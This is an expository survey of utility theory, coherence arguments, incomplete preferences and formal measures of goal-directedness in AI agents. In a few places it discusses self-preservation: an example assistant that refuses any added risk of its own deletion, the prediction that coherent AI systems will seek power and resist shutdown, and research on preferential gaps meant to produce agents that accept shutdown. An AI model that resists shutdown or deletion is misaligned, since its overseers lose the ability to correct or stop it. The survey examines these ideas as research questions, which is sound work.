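Continuity fails for an assistant that refuses to accept any extra risk of deletion, however small, for any gain. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a numerical representation, but each outcome may need a list of utilities instead of just one. The agent compares the first entries, and looks at the next ones only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study the case of a single "infinitely bad" outcome, for which two entries are enough: the probability of avoiding that outcome and an ordinary utility. (Alternatively, as Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove in a more general setting, one can keep a single utility by enlarging the number system to include infinitesimals.)

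Nearly everything an assistant does carries some tiny risk. If avoiding deletion takes absolute priority, the assistant must prefer a plan with a one-in-a-billion smaller chance of deletion, however little that plan achieves. Absolute priority is therefore a worse way to express "safety first" than it may appear. People accept tiny risks for small gains, and even those who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

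### Deriving probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but an assistant may not know how likely it is that last night's backup ran. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. The options in his theory are "acts", each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Suppose we offer the assistant a choice between a prize if the backup ran and the same prize if it didn't. If the assistant prefers to bet that the backup ran, and values the prize equally in both cases, it must think the backup more likely ran than not. If it is indifferent between betting on the backup and betting on at least one head in two fair coin tosses, it gives the backup a probability of 3/4.

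Savage proved that preferences satisfying six axioms determine exactly one probability function, along with a utility function that is unique in the same sense as before. But the agent must be able to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. If "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must rank an act that produces it when the weather is cold. Savage's version of independence is also reasonable only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which state occurs. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to 80" as such a state, because quitting makes it more likely.

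Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids both problems by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

The smoker can therefore give "I live to 80" different probabilities after quitting and after continuing to smoke. Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem in the 1960s. It is weaker than Savage's, because the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. The theorem also uses an axiom, Impartiality, that is hard to justify independently. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". The lack of uniqueness troubles economists who want to infer beliefs from choices. The philosopher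 James Joyce thinks we should expect it, since reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't determine everything an agent believes.

### Goals pursued over time

Many AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards, numbers they receive after each action. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such numbers. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions that preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to be true.

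"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" applies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. This gives every history a utility, and we could define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to that utility. But that reward may depend on the whole history so far. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference".

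Let $s$ be one step, consisting of an observation and the action that follows it, and let $s \cdot A$ be the lottery that begins with $s$ and continues as $A$. The axiom requires each step to have a discount $\gamma(s)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(s)}(s \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(s)}{1+\gamma(s)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(s)}(s \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(s)}{1+\gamma(s)}A$$

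This is easier to understand in terms of utilities, where it becomes

$$u(s \cdot A) - u(s \cdot B) = \gamma(s)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

In other words, putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(s)$. To derive the reward, give the empty history utility 0, define $r(s)$ as the utility of the single step $s$, and let $B$ be the empty history. The equation then becomes

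$$u(s \cdot A) = r(s) + \gamma(s)\,u(A)$$

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. For example, if finishing a task has a reward of 1 and every discount is 0.9, finishing three tasks in a row has a utility of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences have a Markov reward of this kind exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. The proof assistant Lean has also verified this theorem.

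Sending a reminder exactly once is a natural goal, but it fails the fifth axiom if the assistant's observations don't show whether it has already sent one. Sending one reminder is better than sending none, so if the empty history has utility 0, the step "send" must have a positive reward, say 1. Sending two reminders then has utility $1 + \gamma$, which is at least 1 for any discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, but the goal requires it to be less than 1. The first reminder reverses the assistant's preference about sending another, whereas under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two futures can never reverse their order.

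We can make this goal fit the theorem by changing what the assistant observes. If each observation includes the number of reminders sent so far, we can give a reward of 1 for the first reminder, −1 for the second and 0 for any others, without discounting. Alternatively, a designer who can see the full record could supply the rewards. So whether a goal fits the theorem depends partly on what we count as an observation.

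Such repairs don't help if the designer considers two values incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a goal written as a reward can't leave values incomparable or incommensurable.

Finally, to compare policies that run for ever, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its lottery over histories is always at least as good. Abel and Ho describe this rule as natural but only one possible choice. Under this rule, two policies must rank equally if they differ only in situations that neither ever reaches. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains a goal that violates this requirement, because it accepts only one of two policies that behave identically in practice. Someone might well have such a goal if, for example, they care what a courier robot would do in an emergency that never happens.

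## Whether capable agents must satisfy the preference axioms

The usual reason for expecting a capable AI system to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is the coherence argument, which Steve Omohundro put forward in 2007 and 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) and elsewhere.

### The coherence argument

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then runs:

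1. Any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.

Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But a powerful system's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to spot, in which case we would still do best to think of it as coherent.

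People who use the argument often also predict that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down. Harris points out in a summary of *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) that this further assumes we can predict what expected utility maximisers do. That is far from obvious, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales argues that this way of predicting AI behaviour fails.

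### Paying to go round in circles

Each trade in a money pump is acceptable to the agent, but together they leave it worse off by its own preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a dean in 1955 can offer three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher title matters more than an extra $500. But the candidate prefers assistant to full, because an extra $1,000 matters more than the title.

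The candidate starts with the full professorship. The dean charges $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and $20 to return to the full professorship. The candidate has lost $60 and holds the same position as before.

This version doesn't work on a candidate who knows that these three offers are coming. Such a candidate sees that accepting the second offer would lead to accepting the third and ending up with the full professorship again, so the candidate refuses the second offer and stays an assistant professor, having paid $20 for a contract they preferred.

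Gustafsson describes a different money pump that works even if the candidate foresees every offer. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate one, free of charge. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean will offer the assistant one, also free. The candidate would accept this last offer because they prefer assistant to full. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the candidate would choose associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. The candidate prefers the former, so they pay the $20, even though they could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

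The argument assumes that, at each step, the candidate considers only the options that remain. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and the dispute over completeness is largely about whether to accept it.

### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the agent that accepts them. Suppose an AI assistant will buy or sell, at its own price, a ticket that pays $1 if last night's backup ran and another that pays $1 if it didn't. It prices the first at 60 cents and the second at 70. A bookmaker sells it both for $1.30, and since exactly one ticket pays out, the assistant loses 30 cents. If its prices added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it instead, and the assistant would lose 10 cents. Similar bets exploit other violations of the probability axioms. Another version applies to agents that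 update their probabilities in a non-standard way when they learn something.

This argument assumes that the assistant will buy or sell each ticket at a single price. An assistant that buys the first ticket only below 50 cents and sells it only above 70 cents violates this assumption. The argument also constrains only beliefs, so an assistant with flawless probabilities could still have cyclic preferences.

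Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer to the first premise. The courier robot in the earlier example doesn't know whether its light works or has crossed wires. Always taking the bridge earns more in either town than always taking the ferry, so the bridge dominates the ferry. By Wald's theorem, when there are finitely many possible worlds and policies, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of nonzero probabilities over the worlds. "Follow the light" maximises expected utility if the probability that the light works is at least 8/11, "do the opposite" if it is at most 3/11, and "always the bridge" if it is in between, while "always the ferry" doesn't for any probability.

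The proof is geometric. We plot each policy as a point, with its utility in one town on the horizontal axis and its utility in the other on the vertical axis. Policies that choose at random between others fill the area between the points. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of this area, so we can draw a straight line that touches the area there without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities.

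The theorem assumes the robot's utilities, so it can't explain why an agent would have a utility function. It also doesn't require an agent to act on the probabilities it already has. A robot that is 99% sure its light works could do the opposite of what the light indicates every day and still be undominated, because no other policy earns more in the town with crossed wires.

### The objection from incomplete preferences

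Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions, but none of them is about dominated strategies. Dutch books concern beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps connect preferences to losses, but only with extra assumptions about how agents choose. Several readers complained that the title was a quibble about the word "coherence". They may be right, but the first premise still needs an argument.

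Thornley mainly challenges completeness. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot someone adds a dollar to. But an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. It then has a preferential gap. Having to choose doesn't remove the gap, because the agent can choose arbitrarily.

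The standard money pump against such gaps has two steps. The options are the egg (A), the egg with a $1 fee (A−), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and between A− and B.

- **Node 1:** The agent can keep A, or exchange it for B and go on to node 2.
- **Node 2:** The agent can keep B, or exchange it for A−.

Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. It doesn't have to make both, however. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that gave up A at node 1 will refuse A− at node 2 and keep B.

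Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded one option at node 2 for being worse than A, and the only other option was worse still. Both would then be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A at node 1.

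Thornley limits the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned an option down, because an agent that turns down an option for a gamble that goes badly should be free to accept a slightly worse version of that option. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent from keeping the plain egg at node 1 and missing an offer of the egg plus a dollar at node 2, because the agent hadn't turned anything down before. The agent can avoid this loss by choosing a final outcome at the start, one to which it prefers no other available outcome, and then making the exchanges that lead there. If nothing depends on chance and its strict preferences are transitive, it will never have to act against them, since anything better that it could reach later was already available at the start.

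Yudkowsky replied, "Cool, I'll complete it for you then", meaning that an exploiter could swap incomparable goods in whichever direction was profitable, since the agent wouldn't object. But an agent can lack a preference between two goods and still refuse to swap them when it foresees that the swap would lead to a worse outcome.

Two other replies in the same discussion are stronger. First, AI systems may not know what offers are coming, as Thornley came to accept. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, pay a cent to exchange C for B, and pay another to exchange B for A, ending up with A and two cents poorer. An agent that foresaw these offers would avoid the loss, but one that can't foresee them is under some pressure to have transitive preferences. Second, an agent that follows Thornley's rule must act more and more as though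 its preferences were complete. For example, once it has given up the egg for the album, it has to treat the album as better than the egg with a $1 fee. Thornley agrees that enough varied past choices would make the agent's behaviour fit complete preferences, but notes that this could take a very long time.

### Whether past options should matter

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump doesn't force a loss, but argues that it reveals something about the first exchange. By node 2 the egg is gone, so its earlier availability is a sunk cost, and it can't be irrational to swap B for A−. But making both exchanges is irrational, so the mistake must be the first one. More generally, an agent with gaps shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. Gustafsson then uses this precaution against the agent, who starts with the egg and receives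 four offers:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the offers.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and end the offers.
3. Exchange the egg for the album and end the offers.
4. Exchange the egg for the album with a $1 fee.

The agent might accept or refuse the last offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album minus $1, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to the album, so it accepts the third. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with the egg minus $2, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

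Each step assumes that the agent ignores options it has already passed up. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about advanced AI systems, so it requires that they will ignore those options, and a system that follows the rule won't. The comparison with sunk costs also seems weak. People who keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already spent give up something better, whereas an agent that remembers the egg avoids a loss and gives up nothing it prefers.

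Sticking to a plan is less attractive for agents that violate independence. The assistant with a 5% limit on the chance of deleting a file wants to carry out a risky plan if a coin lands tails, but changes its mind once the coin has landed. If it foresees this change, it will pay, say, $1 before the toss to commit itself to the plan. It could stick to the plan without paying, but it would then have to act against its preference after the toss. In the examples with the egg and the album, the agent can stick to a plan without acting against its preferences.

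Gustafsson's arguments against cyclic preferences and for a weak form of independence don't assume completeness. The arguments for transitivity and full independence do, so they fail if completeness fails. Gustafsson offers only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

### A coherence theorem without traders

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell remove the traders. Their agent moves through a series of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The agent has no memory apart from the state, and only the final state has any value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies can't be optimal under any assignment of values to the final states, except one that values them all equally.

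For example, suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, and its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in the first room, it could reach the others but doesn't, so the policy is optimal only if the first room is at least as valuable as the others. The same is true of the second and third rooms, so all three must be equally valuable. In general, if a policy sometimes chooses one final state over another and sometimes does the reverse, it can be optimal only if the two have equal value. A policy can be optimal only for uniform values exactly when a chain of such reversals links every pair of final states.

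The theorem gives every final state a number, so we can test it on an agent with a preferential gap. Suppose the agent makes one choice from one of four starting points:

| Start | Options | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg or album | Egg | Egg |
| 2 | Egg or album | Album | Egg |
| 3 | Album or egg minus $1 | Album | Album |
| 4 | Album or egg minus $1 | Egg minus $1 | Album |

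The first policy reverses itself on both pairs, so by the theorem it is optimal only if all three outcomes are equally valuable. Yet under this policy the agent never takes an option when it prefers another available one. This seems to support Thornley, since the policy fits only a trivial utility function but loses nothing from any starting point.

The result changes if the four starting points are equally likely and the agent chooses its policy in advance. The first policy then gives a 1/4 chance of the egg, a 1/2 chance of the album and a 1/4 chance of the egg minus $1. The second gives a 1/2 chance of the egg and a 1/2 chance of the album. This is the same lottery with the egg in place of the egg minus $1, so the agent should prefer the second policy despite the gap in its preferences. Arbitrary choices that each look harmless can therefore waste money together.

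*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) represents incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions. In simple versions, an agent prefers one option to another when every function in the family ranks it higher. For example, if one function gives the egg 10, the egg minus $1 9 and the album 5, while another gives them 5, 4 and 10, the agent prefers the egg to the egg minus $1 but has no preference between either of them and the album. If the family is finite and the agent can choose policies at random, the geometric argument for the complete class theorem applies again, with utility functions in place of towns. Any policy that no other policy beats on all the functions must maximise some weighted average of them. So an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can have incomplete preferences and still behave like an expected utility maximiser.

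This seems the best reply to Thornley, although it covers only agents that plan for all their possible situations together. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem involves no uncertainty. They note that their proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, but they expect the result to extend to approximately optimal policies, with each reversal limiting how far apart two values can be.

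### Pressure and evidence

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes the weaker claim that incoherence creates pressure towards coherence. An agent may notice that it is wasting resources and change itself, its makers may change it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. In Grace's example, a shopping assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The customer now pays $6 a week and can't use the morning classes. Some utility function would fit this behaviour, but if the assistant wants to save its customer money, it has a reason to change.

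Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and observes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also needn't remove every violation of the axioms. An agent with cyclic preferences can stop wasting money by giving up the cycle, but an agent with preferential gaps may only need to remember its past choices or plan ahead. Either may be easier than putting a dollar value on a wedding album.

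Training may push AI systems towards complete preferences for a different reason. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data generally have to choose between two options and can't call them incomparable. This could teach a system to compare everything, although forced answers don't show that the people or the trained system have complete preferences. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the standard theory economists use to infer preferences from choices also has no room for incommensurable options, because it assumes completeness from the start.

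Vanessa Kosoy thinks that objections to individual axioms miss the point. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats a coherence theorem as evidence that expected utility is a useful model, and doesn't expect a watertight proof to exist. The theories that researchers have successfully built on expected utility are stronger evidence. This is a good reason to use expected utility in a theory of agents, but a much weaker reason to predict that a particular AI system will resist shutdown.

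### What each side would have to show

Defenders of the coherence argument would have to show that capable systems choose policies for many situations at once, or that the memory and planning needed to act with preferential gaps use more resources than removing the gaps would. They would also have to say what the resulting utility function is about, since a prediction of power-seeking depends on that.

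Sceptics need an example of a capable and useful system whose preferential gaps make a lasting difference to its behaviour. Yudkowsky asked Thornley for a concrete case, and Thornley described an agent's preferences but not a working system. The system in the example would have to be uncertain about which choices it will face, because arbitrary choices can add up to a loss under that uncertainty. Some researchers have a practical reason to look for such an example, because they hope to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown.

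## Ruling out definitions of goals that fit everything

If a utility function may depend on everything a system has observed and done, every system maximises one. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the standard proof. Take any policy that doesn't involve chance. For each history $h$ and action $a$, define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

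Any policy maximises some utility function, such as one that gives it 1 at every step and gives less to any policy that behaves differently. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that rewards twitching in exactly that way, so saying that a system maximises a utility function does not rule out any behaviour.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. But if we only watch an agent act in a world without chance, the axioms require only a transitive ranking of histories, and we can always supply one by putting the history the agent chose at the top.

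Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that they meant outcomes, such as which contract someone ends up with. The candidate who paid $60 in a money pump and finished with the same professorship can't be maximising any function of the final contract and bank balance that favours more money. If the whole history counts, though, the candidate may enjoy trading. The theorems therefore rule out some behaviour once we restrict what counts as an outcome, but the axioms don't supply that restriction. A reason to expect AI systems to care mainly about results must come from elsewhere, such as the fact that developers often train them by rewarding results.

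### One behaviour, many goals

A related problem arises when we try to infer a system's goal from its behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

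Suppose a mouse always turns left at a fork. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Habit: turns left whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that goes left could be rational and value left, perverse and value right, or acting from habit and value nothing. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy. Watching the mouse for longer doesn't reveal what it values, because the proof already assumes we know its entire policy.

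This matters if we want to help the mouse. Suppose one direction is worth 1 to it and the other −1. If we carry it left and it values right, our regret is 2, the largest possible. Choosing by coin toss limits our expected regret to 1. An earlier theorem about corrupted rewards implies that we can't do better in general, because whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function.

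Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't solve the problem either. Among the pairs of planner and reward function compatible with a person's behaviour, one has the shortest program. A short extra instruction applies that planner to its reward function to recover the person's policy, and another turns the policy into a habit. The habit explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Similarly, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, so in any reasonable programming language, explanations based on a goal and on its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

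Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated than the habit explanation. It would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem with signs would remain even if this argument were wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. They call these "normative assumptions".

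Beliefs create the same difficulty. As Levine notes, one behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and world model. The mouse may turn left because it wants cheese and believes the cheese is on the left, or because it hates cheese and believes the cheese is on the right.

### Restricting what utility may depend on

The most direct repair is to choose a function $f$ that keeps only some features of a history, and to allow only utility functions of the form

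$$U(h) = u(f(h))$$

If $f$ records only how many pieces of cheese the mouse has eaten, no function of $f$ makes "always left" uniquely best when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem uses a similar restriction, in which only the final state has value.

Choosing $f$ is difficult. If $f$ keeps too little information, it excludes real goals such as keeping a promise, which depends on what happened earlier as well as on how things end up. The definition fits everything again if $f$ keeps too much, even when utility may depend only on the present state of the world. For example, if a robot logs all its actions, the log is part of the present state, so a utility function can reward the robot for having a log that matches its own policy. A useful restriction has to leave out such traces, and someone has to decide which features are traces and which are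 results.

### Comparing agents with devices

Instead of asking whether some goal fits a system, we can ask whether a goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule, as a formal version of the choice between Dennett's stances. A "device" follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal, perhaps with some errors. If $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the average probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

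$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

For a small example, suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and we watch ten trials, with the cheese on each side five times. Let the possible goals be reaching the cheese and avoiding it. An agent takes the best action for its goal except for an unknown rate of error. When we average over all error rates, a particular sequence with $k$ best actions out of ten has probability

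$$\frac{1}{11\binom{10}{k}}$$

A device has some fixed tendency to turn left for each smell. When we average over all tendencies, five identical responses to one smell have probability 1/6, so consistent responses to both smells have probability 1/36.

Always finding the cheese has probability 1/11 if the mouse's goal is to reach it. It has the same probability if the goal is to avoid cheese, because the mouse could be an agent that gets everything wrong, like Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or 77%. With more than two actions, there are several ways to be wrong, so the perverse explanation usually fits worse.

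A mouse that always turns left takes the best action for each of the two goals five times out of ten. This behavior has probability 1/2,772 under the agent hypothesis and still 1/36 under the device hypothesis, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is only about 1%. But if we add "be on the left" and "be on the right" to the list of goals, that probability rises to 62%, so the result depends heavily on which goals we list.

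Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by over 900 to one. The odds of an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even a clumsy route to a place that is hard to reach is unlikely to be an accident. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the method classified it as an agent only if the agent hypotheses allowed for changes of goal. The method gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random was a device, although neither description predicted its movements well.

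These tests used a short list of goals and simple devices. A general version has to consider all possible programs, and simplicity again causes a problem because a device can consist of a general planner with a goal written into it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds only the length of the planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But if agents' planning time isn't penalised, everything may look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty for complicated goals. They don't derive the size of this penalty from any principle.

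### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also treat a goal as a way of predicting behaviour, but they compare it with random guessing instead of with a mechanical rule. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and we calculate it as follows:

1. Choose which variable is the decision and what the utility function $U$ depends on.
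2. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives predictions for agents of every level of competence, with no other assumptions about how they behave.
3. Find the prediction that fits the observed policy best.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

For a policy $\pi$, this gives

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_D \left[\log \pi'(D \mid \text{inputs}) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right]$$

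where $\pi'$ ranges over the policies from step 2, $D$ over the decisions, and $n_D$ is the number of options at each decision.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which has an average score of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. A mouse that always turns left has a MEG of 0 with respect to cheese, since it gets the cheese half the time and predicting its moves from that goal is no better than random guessing.

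The measure avoids Shah's construction because we can choose variables that leave out the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG, and that MEG is always 0 for a goal the decisions can't affect. But a mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because the reversed goal predicts its behaviour just as well. They suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. This separates cheese-seekers from cheese-avoiders, but only by assuming that a system that reliably brings about an outcome doesn't want the opposite.

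MEG can't always separate means from ends, either. If a decision affects a later variable only through earlier ones, MEG is at least as high for the earlier variables as for the later one. A system that is goal-directed about next week will therefore also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps an evaluator who can't wait a week, but the evaluator still can't tell which of the two is the system's ultimate goal.

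MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. MEG fell towards 0 as they made the policy more random. For optimal policies, it also fell as they enlarged the goal region, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they searched over many possible utility functions instead of fixing one, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, and this behaviour fitted a narrower goal.

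The main weakness is that the score depends on the choice of variables. The mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 if we measure its goal-directedness towards its own position. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. The score also depends on the situations a system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different surroundings.

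### Goals as short descriptions

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, accepts that every behaviour maximises some utility function but proposes program length as the test of goal-directedness. A short program can make a robot twitch. Describing the twitches as the pursuit of a goal would take a longer program, because it would also need a utility function and a planner.

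Vanessa Kosoy develops a similar idea into a definition. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by rewards fixed in advance, it also looks for the goal. In simplified form, the goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,\zeta}\left[\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U) - K(\zeta)\right]$$

Here $K$ is description length, $U$ is a possible utility function, and $\zeta$ is a set of beliefs about the environment. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ according to $U$ and $\zeta$. A system is goal-directed if its goal and beliefs are short to state but any program that does at least as well as the system is long. The $U$ that gives the highest score is the system's utility function.

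Orseau and colleagues mention the neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it is a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. If the network takes a million bits to describe, the shortest program that plays as well takes 900,000, and the rules of Go with some beliefs about opponents take 10,000, then the network scores at least 890,000. Shah's utility function can't produce a high score because it contains the entire policy, and so takes about a million bits. The mouse that always turns left scores almost nothing for any goal because its policy is so short.

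The figure of 900,000 bits assumes a limit on computing time. Given longer than the age of the universe, a very short program could play Go perfectly by working through every possible game, so the network's score would be far lower without a time limit. A usable version has to set this limit, and the scores will depend on it.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents this approach as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, since Kosoy thinks behaviour alone can reveal a utility function. However, their theorem still holds. Kosoy's definition excludes the perverse planner by considering only how well a system does at its supposed goal. It also penalises goals for their length, which excludes those that merely copy the policy. It is reasonable to assume that agents are fairly good at getting what they want, but this is the sort of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need.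 The disagreement is mostly about whether such an assumption belongs in the definition of a goal or is an extra fact about people.

Kosoy wants to use the definition to align AI systems. Physicalist superimitation, formerly called PreDCA, is a hypothetical design for a system that learns its user's values and acts on them. Roughly, the system would use infra-Bayesian physicalism to work out which programs the universe is running, and look among them for agents that influenced its own creation. It would identify one of these as its user, infer the user's utility function from the user's behavior, and pursue it with its own, greater abilities. The design is meant to avoid copying the user's mistakes along with the user's aims, as ordinary imitation would.

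The plan relies on the system inferring goals correctly. If a man keeps putting off a medical appointment, the system has to decide whether he is trying to look after his health and doing it badly, or trying to avoid doctors and succeeding. Kosoy's definition favours whichever goal gets the higher score, and nobody has shown that this would match the man's own considered view. The answer may also depend on where the system draws the boundary around him.

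### Measurements on language models

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only on small simulated worlds. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) studied an easier question in trained language models, which is how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone has given it. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. For example, a model isn't fully goal-directed in this sense if it can measure objects accurately and compare the results, but takes too few measurements when it has to do both.

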